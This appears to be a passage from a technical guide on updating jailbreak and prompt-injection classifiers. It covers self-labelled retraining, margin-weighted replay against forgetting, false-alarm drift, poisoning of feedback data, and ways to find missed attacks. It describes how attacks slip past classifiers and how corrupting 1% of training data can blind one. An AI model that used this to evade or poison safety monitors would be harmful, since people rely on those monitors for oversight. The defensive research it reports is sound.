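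The trigger detected 95.5% of prompts from ten jailbreak techniques. Its published precision implies that it also fired on about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. The classifier needed a median of two updates, each on one prompt, to reach its best detection rate on a technique; the maximum was 38.

A trigger of this kind can't help with attacks that look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats, its trigger never fired on false claims about territory or on dangerous safety advice, so AdaptiveGuard learned nothing about either. The trigger might also miss a polite request to forward invoices.

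Another option is to store past attacks and look them up. Peng and colleagues tested a version that finds the five stored attacks most similar to a new prompt and shows them as examples to the classifier, which is a language model. Adding an attack takes seconds, and removing a bad entry is just as easy. But this method reduced attack success less than retraining did. It also requires a classifier that can read examples, and the usual DeBERTa encoders can't.

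The form of retraining that takes the least work uses the classifier's own verdicts as labels. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a classifier retrained every week on its own labels detected 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as many as one retrained on human labels. Without retraining, it detected 95.8%. Self-labelling worked here, despite the advice never to use the old classifier's score as a label, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the classifier to recognise nearly all the new ones.

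The method is fragile. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained monthly, the detection rate at a 0.3% false positive rate was 95.6%, compared with 95.5% without retraining. Retraining weekly on only the half of the data the classifier was least sure about also gave no benefit, probably because those labels were the most likely to be wrong. SESG can focus on hard samples because their correct labels are already known.

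### Forgetting old attacks

A neural network trained only on new data can lose much of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) groups the remedies into three kinds. One penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Another, called replay, mixes stored examples into the new training data. The third adds new weights for each task, which is difficult when the classifier has to respond quickly. Protecting old knowledge too strongly makes new attacks harder to learn.

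Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, use replay to train the defended language model itself, without a separate classifier. The model learns to resist nine kinds of injection, one after another. For each stored attack *x*, the researchers calculate a margin:

*m* = log P(safe answer | *x*) − log P(unsafe answer | *x*)

A low margin means the model is close to giving the unsafe answer or already scores it above the safe one. The chance of replaying an example with margin *m* is proportional to e^(−*m*/η), where η controls how much more often low-margin examples are replayed. If η is 1, an example whose margin is 2 lower than another's is about seven times as likely to be replayed.

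Sood and colleagues measure forgetting by comparing how well the model resists each earlier attack at the end of training with how well it did just after learning that attack:

backward transfer = average over earlier attacks of (final success in resisting − success just after learning)

If the model resisted 95% of an attack at first and 80% at the end, that attack would contribute −0.15.

| Version | Attack success rate | Backward transfer |
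|---|---|---|
| Replay favours low margins | 3.5% | +0.028 |
| Replay treats all examples equally | 16.3% | +0.003 |
| Replay favours low margins, different training objective | 33.5% | −0.231 |

Equal replay was enough to prevent forgetting on average, so the main benefit of favouring low-margin examples was better resistance overall. Replay doesn't guarantee retention, since the version in the last row lost 23 percentage points on earlier attacks. The training objective mattered more than how the researchers chose the examples.

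The simplest way to update a small classifier is usually to retrain it from the base model on all the data, as Sangfor does. If that becomes too slow, a team could copy COPA's idea and replay old attacks that score just above the threshold.

### Rising false alarms

Every update adds attacks to the training data, and a classifier can learn to flag whatever those attacks have in common. Akhi's classifier, for example, started flagging nearly all encoded text after training on encoded attacks. Generating harmless examples that share the attacks' common features reduces this risk. Setting each version's threshold on fresh harmless outputs keeps the overall false positive rate steady.

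A classifier can get a high F1 score even if it flags every prompt. After AdaptiveGuard's updates, its F1 on ordinary prompts was 85%, compared with 80% when the researchers retrained all its weights. Yang and colleagues interpret the gap as less forgetting. But 640 of the 954 test prompts were unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would also score 80% if F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, as is usual. The fully retrained version may therefore have stopped distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones, which is more likely because the updates contained only attacks. In that case, its 100% detection of new jailbreaks wouldn't show that it can recognize them.

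### Attackers who poison the feedback

Updating a classifier on new attacks means training it on text that attackers wrote, so they can try to influence what it learns. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that corrupting 1% of a classifier's training data could raise its false positive rate on a chosen kind of harmless text to 100%, or its miss rate on harmful requests to 96%.

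Huang and colleagues tested two defences. The first, a model that screened incoming examples, missed 10% of the poisoned ones and rejected about 4% of the clean ones. For the second, they generated the variants with a model trained to resist injection, which reduced false positives on legal questions from 98% to zero. But their attacks used fixed wording, and they expect an adaptive attacker to do better against both defences.

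Poisoning can be hard to detect from the overall false-positive rate. When the researchers targeted single subjects, false positives averaged 78% on the targeted subject and under 5% on others. If invoices made up 1% of an assistant's traffic, flagging 78% of them would add less than 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. A release check should therefore measure false positives separately for each tool, format and common subject, using harmless data kept out of the update cycle.

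Sangfor has people confirm every threat, partly to keep poisoned examples out of the training data. A classifier that retrains on its own labels lacks this check. Limiting how many training samples can come from one sender or incident also helps.

### Misses that nobody notices

A team has to find the attacks its classifier missed before it can learn from them, and reading random unflagged outputs is a slow way to do that. With one attack per 1,000 outputs and a classifier that detects 82% of attacks, a person would have to read about 5,500 unflagged outputs to find one missed attack.

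Looking for the effects of an attack is more efficient. The monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* starts from harmful answers and separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. It then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and raises an alarm if the model's answers cover at least five kinds of harm. On two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were new to the system, the monitor detected 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, while the retrained classifier detected 10% and 14%. The monitor is too slow to screen every prompt, but it can find new attacks for training the classifier.

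A team that runs an agent could start from risky actions instead. For each message the agent sent outside the company, a program could find the text that the address came from and rerun the agent without that text, as a person would when labelling a failed run. This wouldn't find attacks that only change the agent's answer, so the team would still need reports from users.

With two independent methods, a team can also estimate roughly how many attacks both missed. Suppose the classifier found 40 real attacks last month and the check on actions found 20, of which 10 were among the 40. The check found a quarter of the attacks the classifier found. If it also found a quarter of all attacks, there were about 80 in total. The two methods together found 50, so both missed about 30. The true number is probably higher, because attacks that evade one method tend to evade the other.

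### What to measure

Timing each step from an attack's first appearance to its coverage by the classifier shows which step needs work. Suppose the first copy of the invitation arrived on 1 March, the team noticed the theft on 12 March, and the new classifier reached all users on 16 March. Halving the 11 days it took to notice the theft would save more than five days, while halving the four days for retraining and release would save two. The team can find the true first date by running the new classifier over stored tool outputs, which may also reveal other victims.

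| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Time from first sighting to coverage | Record the dates of the first copy, discovery, quick fix and full release |
| Detection of new variants | Use variants from a person or model that supplied none of the training data |
| Retention of old attacks | Compare each technique's detection rate with the rate just after the update that introduced it |
| False-positive rate | Test on a fixed harmless set and on recent traffic, by tool and subject |
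| Harmless tasks stopped | Run ordinary tasks with the old and new versions |
| Attack success against the complete agent | Run the same attacks with each version and with no classifier, then search for new ones |
| Source of each discovery | Count the misses that the team found before a user or outsider reported them |
| Failed updates | Count the rounds that the team reversed or finished by hand |

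How well the classifier detects new variants should count most when judging whether an update worked. If it catches the original invitation but misses a version that presents the forwarding as company policy, it has probably memorised the original wording.

To compare two versions of the classifier, the team should run both on the same stored attacks and look at the attacks that only one of them catches. Suppose the new version misses 12 attacks that the old one caught, and catches 3 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so the team should find out what the 12 missed attacks have in common before releasing the update.
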